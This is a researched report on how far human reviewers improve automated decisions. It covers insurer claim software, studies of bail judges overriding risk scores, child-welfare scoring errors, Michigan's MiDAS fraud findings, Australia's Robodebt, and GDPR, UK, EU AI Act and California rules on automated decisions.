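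These laws leave out many patients. States generally cannot regulate coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California. Federal law also exempts many large employers' health plans from state insurance rules.

Some states already had rules on reviewing claims when ProPublica published its findings, by which time Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade. California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner there, doubted that a review lasting seconds could comply. Maryland's regulator said that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty meeting that state's requirements.

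A minimum review time would be easy to check, but a doctor could meet it by leaving a file open. It would also waste time on obvious cases. Regulators could learn more by requiring insurers to record whether the clinician opened the file, how long each decision took and how often the clinician rejected the software's proposal. Cigna already counted its doctors' PxDx cases every month for their scorecards.

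## Judges who can overrule a risk score

Cigna's doctors had almost no time to disagree with the computer, but American bail judges often disagree with software. Court records show what many of the defendants did next, so bail cases are good for studying whether overrides improve decisions.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge may also set cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to get out. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which uses facts such as age and criminal record to predict whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judge is free to ignore the score.

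A judge can err by releasing a defendant who then misses court or commits a crime, or by jailing one who would have done neither. Everyone involved will know who made the first error. A defendant jailed by mistake may lose his job or home, but nobody can prove that the judge was wrong, because the defendant was never released.

### The New York simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could choose better than New York City's judges. They used cases from 2008 to 2013 and gave the algorithm only information the judges had at the hearing. The algorithm predicted risk by combining many small decision trees, each of which sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions.

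The researchers then simulated a policy that jails the defendants with the highest predicted risk. If the policy jailed as many people as the judges had, crime fell by up to 24.7%. If it allowed as much crime as before, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, but violent crime fell too. The policy could also reduce racial disparities in who went to jail.

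No court used this policy. The simulation releases some people whom the judges had jailed, and their behaviour had to be estimated.

### What jailed defendants would have done

Suppose an algorithm would release 1,000 defendants, but judges released only 900 and jailed the other 100. Of the 900, 90 (10%) missed court or were arrested again. To evaluate the algorithm, a researcher needs the rate for all 1,000.

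If none of the 100 jailed defendants would have caused trouble, the rate is 9%. If all of them would have, it is 19%. Assuming they resemble the other 900 gives 10%. But the judges may have jailed them for a good reason that the data do not record, such as a threat to a witness, and the 10% estimate would then make the algorithm look safer than it is.

Researchers get round this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. In many courts, defendants see whichever judge happens to be on duty, so different judges see similar groups of people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and treats the ten with the highest risk scores as if they had been jailed. That leaves two groups of 80 released defendants, all with known outcomes. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes than the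 strict judge's 80, the algorithm was better at picking whom to jail.

This comparison covers only the algorithm's choices among people whom a lenient judge released. To estimate the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where nobody's outcome would be missing. This gave an estimate of 14.7%.

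They repeated this for defendants below each risk-score cut-off. Releasing only the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, about 84% of the total, would have led to a misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who also released 84% but had a misconduct rate of 17% would have chosen worse than the algorithm. The comparison has to use the same release rate because a judge who simply preferred to release more people could otherwise look like a poor predictor.

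The method depends on three main assumptions. Cases must be assigned to judges at random, at least within the same shift. The line must continue in the same direction beyond the judges' actual release rates, which is easier to believe when several judges already release nearly everyone, as they did for most risk groups. And judges must be trying to prevent misconduct, not pursuing some other aim. Without the estimates based on leniency, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges being worse than the algorithm, depending on what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

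### The overrides of 62 judges

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm was a simple points system. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

On average, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than following the algorithm would have at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

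The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% estimate. Its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 97%, while the interval for the 90% estimate starts at about 78%. The share of judges who beat the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to about 22%.

A judge's record in the first half of the period helped predict their record in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten about 95% of the judges. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only arrests for violent crime.

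Economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that "at least 20%" of judges in New York make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. His method allows for judges having preferences or information that the data don't show. Because 20% is a minimum, his estimate is compatible with the 90% figure, which depends on stronger assumptions and comes from one city.

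### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode risk scores no less often than the others. They had about as much experience and a similar mix of political affiliations, but were less likely to be former police officers.

Both groups used the facts behind the score in largely the same way, so the difference seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the others gave more weight to race.

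The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next few shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. This resembles the inconsistency Dawes found in admissions, but it has a specific cause.

The "better" group probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm, because the researchers put a judge in it unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse. The group as a whole still had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's.

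Some of that lead may have come from how these judges helped defendants, rather than from how well they predicted behaviour. They imposed supervision and drug and alcohol conditions more often. If treatment keeps a defendant out of trouble, the judge has improved the outcome without predicting it better, and an algorithm that only chooses between release and jail could not do the same.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

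In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a score called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses the defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history, and a formula turns the results into a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases.

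| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Random assignment offers another way to deal with the missing outcomes, because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without bail. If ten fewer of these people are released without bail in one group, ten more must have had bail set. Researchers can therefore compare the errors in the two groups without knowing what any one person would have done.

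When judges saw the score, their decisions moved slightly towards its recommendations but did not become more accurate. Following the recommendations in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, mainly by imposing bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

This result seems to conflict with the finding about the 62 judges because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the formula as it stood, which recommended bail far more often than the judges imposed it. A score can rank defendants well and still lead to bad decisions if the cut-off is too strict. A court that removed its judges would need both a good ranking and a suitable cut-off.

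### Scores that a fault had made wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what happened when a risk score, unlike those in the bail studies, did not work as designed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

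A technical fault sometimes made the system read zeros in place of a family's real history and display the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

Hotline workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low and in 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had noticed real problems.

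The workers could hear the caller and look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and new staff who train with the score might be less able to notice its mistakes. Even so, more than half of the wrongly flagged families were still investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured success mostly by agreement with the corrected score. Their results are good evidence that people can catch faulty inputs, but weaker evidence that people can improve on a correctly calculated score. The fault also made review more useful than usual, because it added errors that the workers had the information to recognise.

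### Removing, restricting or explaining overrides

Angelova and colleagues calculate that automating release decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. They also point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released people from 15.9% to 14.7%. Total misconduct would still rise, from about 132 incidents per 1,000 defendants to 147, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. A city might accept that increase in return for detaining no one before trial.

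Allowing only the best judges to override the risk score would keep the benefit of their decisions and prevent most of the harm from overrides, but the best judges are hard to identify. Each judge had about 600 cases, and the researchers considered the individual estimates too imprecise to measure any one judge's skill reliably. A court that used these estimates to rank its judges would bar some good ones from overriding.

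Restricting which decisions judges can override would be easier. Under approve-only automation, a defendant could be released on the score alone, but only a judge could jail one. In the mid-Atlantic city, this would have released the roughly one defendant in ten whom judges jailed against the algorithm's advice. It would also have released anyone with a low score who had just threatened a witness, so the rule would need a way to escalate such cases to a judge. None of these studies tested this design.

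Courts could also require judges to give written reasons for an override. This would create a record to compare later with outcomes, and it might discourage judges from overriding a score because they are having a bad day. However, judges already have an incentive to follow the software. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) notes that the risk predictions themselves had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if the defendant later offends.

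A rule that demands reasons only for overrides would strengthen that incentive. More pressure does not necessarily make judges more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. It would be better to require reasons for every decision to jail someone, whether or not it matches the score, and to tell judges regularly how the people they released behaved.

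### Rearrest as a measure of danger

All the bail studies count arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime because police miss many offences and arrest some innocent people. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a score trained on those arrests will rate them as more dangerous. A judge who knows this and releases them more often could look less accurate in the data while being fairer.

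Counting only arrests for violent crime reduces the effect of where police choose to look, but doesn't eliminate it. Arrests for minor offences depend more on those choices. Missed court dates are a different problem, because forgetting a date doesn't make a defendant dangerous, and a text message might have brought him to court.

Biased policing could affect the records used to build risk scores, but that is not a good reason to trust judges' instincts instead. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from judges treating defendants differently when their risk of misconduct was the same. That estimate also uses recorded misconduct, so biased policing could affect it.

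### Liberty and the right to a judge

Some people would object to automated detention even if the score were more accurate than any judge. They think the state should not detain unconvicted people because of what similar people have done, and that defendants should be able to answer the case against them before a person who can release them.

The data give this objection some support. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released some high-risk defendants whom the algorithm had recommended jailing, and the city's figures imply that about 29% of them went on to miss court or be arrested again. The defendants whom judges kept in jail may have been riskier, but detaining the whole group would still have jailed many people who would have come to court and not been arrested again.

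But a judge's involvement does not guarantee that the defendant is heard before the decision is made. In that city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing began. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Someone who believes that only a judge should take away a person's liberty should also want the judge to listen before deciding, which would take more time than these courts gave.

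## Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find that people had committed fraud, set the penalty and start collecting it, often without any member of staff judging the case. MiDAS applied fixed if-then rules, and a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*. The state later reversed most of the fraud findings.

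### From a wage report to a fraud finding

People who claim unemployment benefits in Michigan report to the agency every two weeks, while employers report wages every quarter. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains how MiDAS compared the two. The agency asked employers how much a worker had earned in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If an employer did not provide these figures, MiDAS divided the quarterly total equally among the weeks.

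Suppose a roofer earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining nine weeks. MiDAS would credit him with $400 in every week, including the nine in which he earned nothing. It would then flag him because he would appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

It then sent a questionnaire. The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of possible reasons. MiDAS recorded fraud for anyone who chose "I needed the money", or who said that someone else had filed or reported for them, even if they had answered no to the first question.

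People had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they did not reply, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. The agency's previous questionnaire had warned people about this, but the new one did not.

Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the person caused it by an intentional false statement or omission, but MiDAS had no way to determine intent.

The penalty was four times the overpayment, or twice if the overpayment was under $500, plus interest of 1% a month. Khadija Cole's notice credited her with $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in spring 2014, which suggests that the figure was an average. MiDAS calculated an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole had not answered the questionnaire. She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency while she was bankrupt, so her case shows how the debt grew but not that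 she was innocent.

A person who did not appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment. If they did not pay, MiDAS had the tax authorities divert their refunds to the agency. If the refunds did not cover the amount demanded, the agency took part of their wages.

### Teddy Broe's tax refund

Teddy Broe collected unemployment benefits in 2013 and then stopped using his online account with the agency because he no longer needed it. On 15 July 2014, the agency found that he had been ineligible. It had sent its messages to that account, and Broe did not protest. Penalties and interest brought his debt to more than $8,000.

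He wrote to the agency in April 2015 to appeal and explain why he had missed the messages. In May the agency took his tax refunds. It first rejected his appeal as too late, but it reconsidered, decided in his favour on 4 November, and later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) gives this account of his case.

Many others could have missed their notices in the same way. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it often sent notices to people whose benefits had ended. Its emails told them to check their accounts but did not mention fraud. When the post office returned a letter, MiDAS kept sending mail to the same address.

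Protesting on time did not always stop the agency from collecting. The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested on time. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. At the end of September, almost ten months after the first notice, the agency accepted that he had been eligible all along and had hidden nothing.

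### The state's review of its findings

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an early review, which, according to the Associated Press (2017), covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, then called for a review of all the automated findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

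| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The review left out another 4,955 cases that had already been settled on appeal. The agency counted 49,910 people in all, some with more than one case. It did not say how many of them had a finding reversed, but if the reversals were spread evenly, the number would be more than 30,000.

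In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that it had overpaid the person but that the person had not intended to commit fraud. The person might still owe the overpayment, but not a penalty of four times that amount.

### What the investigators changed

The error rate in the table is almost 50% lower for cases that reached an investigator, but the investigators may not account for all of that difference. The agency's reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, whether or not the person had lied. When US Department of Labor officials examined a set of fraud cases, most were of this kind. The 85% is therefore partly a result of how the agency did the review. The cases that reached an investigator may also have been different to begin with.

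Even the number of cases in each group is uncertain. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but by August it counted 22,589. It also once estimated that only 14.8% of all findings might have been automatic, whereas the table implies 64%.

Whether a person was involved in a finding depends on what counts as involvement. An employee might open a case or record that no reply had arrived, and MiDAS would then make the finding, usually at night. In one claimant's case, MiDAS issued a finding and closed the case within seconds, outside office hours, but the agency's witness still attributed the finding to an examiner.

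Even with a person involved, 44% of fraud findings failed the later review, and this figure is more informative than the gap between the two rates. Staff who made fraud findings used the same if-then rules as the software, and those rules required a finding of fraud if the claimant had not replied. An examiner's review under these rules was nominal, however much time the examiner had.

The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 cases with staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 47.5%. The table converts the report's percentages to rates per 1,000 findings.

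| Reason for the reversal | Per 1,000 findings |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 342 |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 71 |
| Information arrived after the decision | 36 |
| There had been no overpayment | 24 |
| The hearing office sent the case back | 2 |
| **All reversals** | **475** |

The averaging rule accounts for 72% of these reversals. A more diligent examiner might have prevented about a fifth of them, 71 by phoning the claimant and 24 by checking the sums.

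### Silence as an admission

Treating silence as an answer is fair only if the silence is evidence about the person. In the refill example at the start, the doctor whose silence let a prescription go through at least knew about the arrangement. Michigan's claimants often did not know that anyone had asked them a question.

Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, of whom 200 lied and 800 did not. If 70% of each group fail to reply, MiDAS records fraud for 140 liars and 560 honest people, so 80% of its findings are wrong. The people who did not reply include the same proportion of liars as the full 1,000, so their failure to reply is not evidence of fraud.

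The result is still poor even if dishonest people are much more likely than honest people to ignore the questionnaire. If all 200 dishonest people ignore it and only 30% of the honest people do, MiDAS makes 440 findings, and 240 of them are wrong.

Michigan treated a failure to reply as proof of intent, the part of fraud for which it is the weakest evidence. A failure to reply might justify a smaller step, such as a second letter, a phone call or a pause in current payments until the person gets in touch.

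### What a reviewer could have cured

A reviewer could have helped most in judging intent. An examiner who read that someone else had reported for a claimant could have asked who and why, and might have learned that a relative was helping a confused person. MiDAS could only match the answer to a rule. Most of the reversed findings concerned people who had not meant to cheat, so this part of the failure does support keeping a human reviewer.

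The agency's staff seem to have provided some of this protection before MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm hired by the state, reported that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive, and advised the agency to reverse that culture. CSG still proposed keeping an examiner, who would review the software's recommended decision but would need a manager's approval to reject it. This would have made it easier for the examiner to agree with the software than to correct it.

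A reviewer could have done little about averaging, because the roofer's quarterly total doesn't show which weeks he worked. The reviewer would have needed weekly figures from the employer, and the agency found that employers were often slow to provide them. The effective solution was to stop using averages as proof, which the Department of Labor eventually required.

A reviewer required to follow the rule on unanswered questionnaires would also have applied it, but one free to depart from it could have noticed returned letters and tried another address. Michelle Davison phoned the agency in December 2014 and gave her new address, a homeless shelter in Flint. A person with her file open could have seen that the questionnaire had gone to her old address. The agency never sent it again, and it issued a fraud finding against her less than three weeks after her call.

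Slow appeals were a separate problem. A reviewer at the start would have reduced the number of people who needed to appeal, but would not have shortened the wait for the rest. Bauserman needed a rule barring the agency from taking his refund while his protest was undecided, and Broe needed the 30 days to begin when he learned of the finding. The agency could have made either change and kept the software.

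### One wrong rule and many scattered mistakes

If 100 examiners each decided 500 cases and wrongly accused 5% of people through haste or misreading, they would make 2,500 wrong findings, scattered among people with little in common. A rule that wrongly accused the 5% of people who worked for only part of a quarter would make the same number of wrong findings, but all of them would fall on that group.

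A second examiner will often disagree with scattered mistakes and so correct many of them, but a second review that follows the same faulty rule will correct none of the rule's errors. A roofer who loses his job every winter will also face the same accusation each time, while someone wrongly accused by a careless examiner will probably get a better one next year. Averaging does the most harm to people with irregular work, who are among the likeliest to need unemployment benefits.

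A faulty rule is easier to find and undo than scattered mistakes, provided someone looks. An agency can search its records for every case in which it averaged wages, but to find scattered mistakes it would have to reopen all 50,000 files. Checking would also have taken little work. If the agency had judged 20 of the computer's first findings by its own later standard, it could have expected to reverse about 17.

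Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a 2021 ruling by the same federal court. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015, when MiDAS had been running for 22 months, after staff told her that it was finding fraud too often. The agency kept using MiDAS, but Government Technology reports that a person then had to verify each fraud finding.

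### The lawsuits

A federal lawsuit filed in April 2015 led to the first remedy. In January 2017 a judge approved an agreement that stopped collection on fraud findings unless staff had individually reviewed and confirmed them, according to the Associated Press (2017). The final settlement the next month required the agency to review its automatic findings. The agency also reviewed its other findings, and by August it was refunding $20.8 million. According to a state analysis cited by the Small Business Association of Michigan, the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years during the MiDAS period, though some of the growth may have come from correct findings.

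Refunds did not compensate people for what they had lost while they were without the money. Bauserman sued for damages in September 2015, and the state argued first that he had sued too late and then that the law allowed no such claim. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations like the ones he alleged. The state settled for $20 million that October, subject to court approval (The Detroit News' *Michigan to settle 2015 UIA false fraud case for $20M* (2022)).

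A third case, against two contractors and several officials, went worse for the claimants. The judge saw strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures were unfair but refused to let the claimants sue as a group, because the system had harmed them in different ways. For example, some never received a notice, while others received a confusing one. In 2023 an appeals court held that Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune, as FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* records. It reasoned that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and that no earlier case had clearly made such treatment unlawful.

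### Robodebt

Australia used the same kind of averaging on a larger scale. According to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*, its Robodebt programme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each.

Averaging also shifts the burden of proof to the person accused. An agency that relies on an average has not shown that the person earned anything in a particular week, so the person has to show that they did not, which requires old payslips or a cooperative former employer. Michigan's agency had trouble getting weekly figures from employers even with government authority, and someone who left the job years ago is unlikely to do better.

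The programme ended after a Federal Court ruling that it was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023. A sealed section of its report referred six officials to the national anti-corruption commission. The anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate, saying an investigation "would not add value in the public interest" (IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). It later reopened the matter and heard 39 witnesses in private (Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*). It found that two of the six had acted corruptly, but no prosecution followed, according to On Line Opinion's *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*.

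The Royal Commission also proposed a national body to audit automated decisions, and the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, was still calling for one in November 2026. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports the group's warning about a tool that sets how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the human assessor in each case is not allowed to correct the result.

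## Laws that require a human decision

Australia's home-care assessors may not correct the tool's result, yet a person still takes part in every decision. Whether such a small part is enough is a legal question in the EU, the UK and California, which have general rules on automated decisions. (Narrower laws cover single fields, such as the licensing rules that Utah waived for AI prescriptions and the state statutes on insurance denials.)

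Suppose software scores a warehouse job applicant's written answers 31 out of 100 and marks her application red. A clerk sees the score and clicks "reject" ten seconds later. Some of the applicant's rights depend on whether the clerk or the software rejected her.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects.

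The prohibition covers a case that meets three conditions:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision is "based solely on automated processing".
- It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

An explanatory passage in the GDPR gives examples of the automated decisions Article 22 covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The article does not distinguish between granting and refusing, so it can also apply to systems that automate only approvals.

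An organisation may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

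Article 22 does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, but regulators have partly clarified this. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised its own and the EU regulators' guidance in 2019. Under that guidance, reviewers must weigh up the recommendation, not just make a token gesture, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

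### The SCHUFA judgment

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose which facts it had used or how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

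The Court rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If the Court had accepted the argument, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

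The ruling allowed SCHUFA to continue credit scoring if one of the exceptions applied, but the German court seriously doubted whether German law provided one.

The Court also did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Even careful loan officers would refuse most applicants with very poor scores, so a court would also need to know what the officers looked at and how long they took.

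### The UK's looser rule and the EU's proposal

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) explains that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and permit most automated decisions, subject to safeguards. An organisation must inform the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted.

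The UK's amended version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines solely automated decisions more clearly than the EU's. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases have such involvement. A future government could therefore declare whether a quick check is enough.

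The details are still unsettled. The regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. It expected to finish that summer, but on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

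The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. It would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would remove one of the main obstacles for employers and lenders. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. As of May 2026 the EU had not loosened its limits on automated hiring decisions, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

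### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the decision. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and public benefits. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as the circumstances require:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
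- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

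Most of these requirements describe what an overseer must be able to do. Outside biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each case, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. It also sets no minimum time for a review. An employer could train its clerks about automation bias, give them an override button and still expect them to clear six applications a minute. At that speed, however, the employer would have trouble showing that the clerks could interpret the scores.

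These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

### California's rules

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a human in making significant decisions about employment, education, housing, lending or healthcare. Businesses already using software this way must comply by 1 January 2027.

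California defines human involvement more precisely than the EU does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions isn't met, the business must tell people about the technology before using it and explain, on request, how the technology reached its result. People can also opt out of the automated decision, with some exceptions, such as when the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

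In September 2026, California banned employers from firing workers based on AI alone. How much the ban protects workers depends on what a manager must do for a firing to no longer count as based on AI alone.

### The ten-second rejection

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case very similar to the warehouse applicant's. A recruiting manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager reads the green candidates' files but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager was trained to review every score.

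A single hiring round can therefore include human decisions about strong candidates and automated decisions about weak ones. The ICO found that most of the employers it dealt with described their tools as decision support, but that the tools were in practice making decisions. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37% said they had fully automated rejections.

| Rules | Does the clerk's click make it a human decision? | What follows for the applicant |
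|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, under regulators' guidance | The rejection is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK | No, on the ICO's reading | The rejection is lawful if she can learn about it, respond, reach a person and contest it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The duties do not depend on this | From December 2027, the clerk must be able to understand and override the score |
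| California | No, if the clerk looked only at the score | From January 2027, she is entitled to notice and an explanation |

The EU's exceptions are hard to apply to this case. The employer could have paid someone to read the answers, so it is hard to argue that automation was necessary under the present wording, and consent means little if the applicant would lose her chance of the job by refusing. The SCHUFA ruling would help her most if a separate company had produced the score. If the employer runs the software itself, the same organisation produces the score and makes the decision, and the dispute again depends on what the clerk did in ten seconds.

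In California, a job applicant might have no right to opt out of an automated decision. The state's rules exempt hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, as long as the tools work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

Under the UK's rules, an employer can save staff time by admitting that software is making the decisions. Suppose the warehouse rejects 900 people. Reviewing each of them for five minutes would take 75 hours. If the employer instead declares the rejections automated and 5% of those rejected ask for a review, the share that Cigna expected to appeal its denials, 45 reviews of 20 minutes each would take 15 hours. Those 45 people would get a better review than a five-minute check, but no person would review the other 855 rejections.

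The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes between human involvement, which comes before a decision, and human intervention, which comes afterwards and only on request. A later review may be nearly as good as an earlier one for someone refused a loan, but it is worth much less to a job applicant once the job has gone to someone else.

### The case for a right to a human decision

The case for these laws rests on dignity as well as accuracy. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, links Article 22 to human dignity and to the idea that nobody should become the "mere object of a machine decision". Respecting the warehouse applicant's dignity would mean that someone hears her, gives her reasons and can make an exception.

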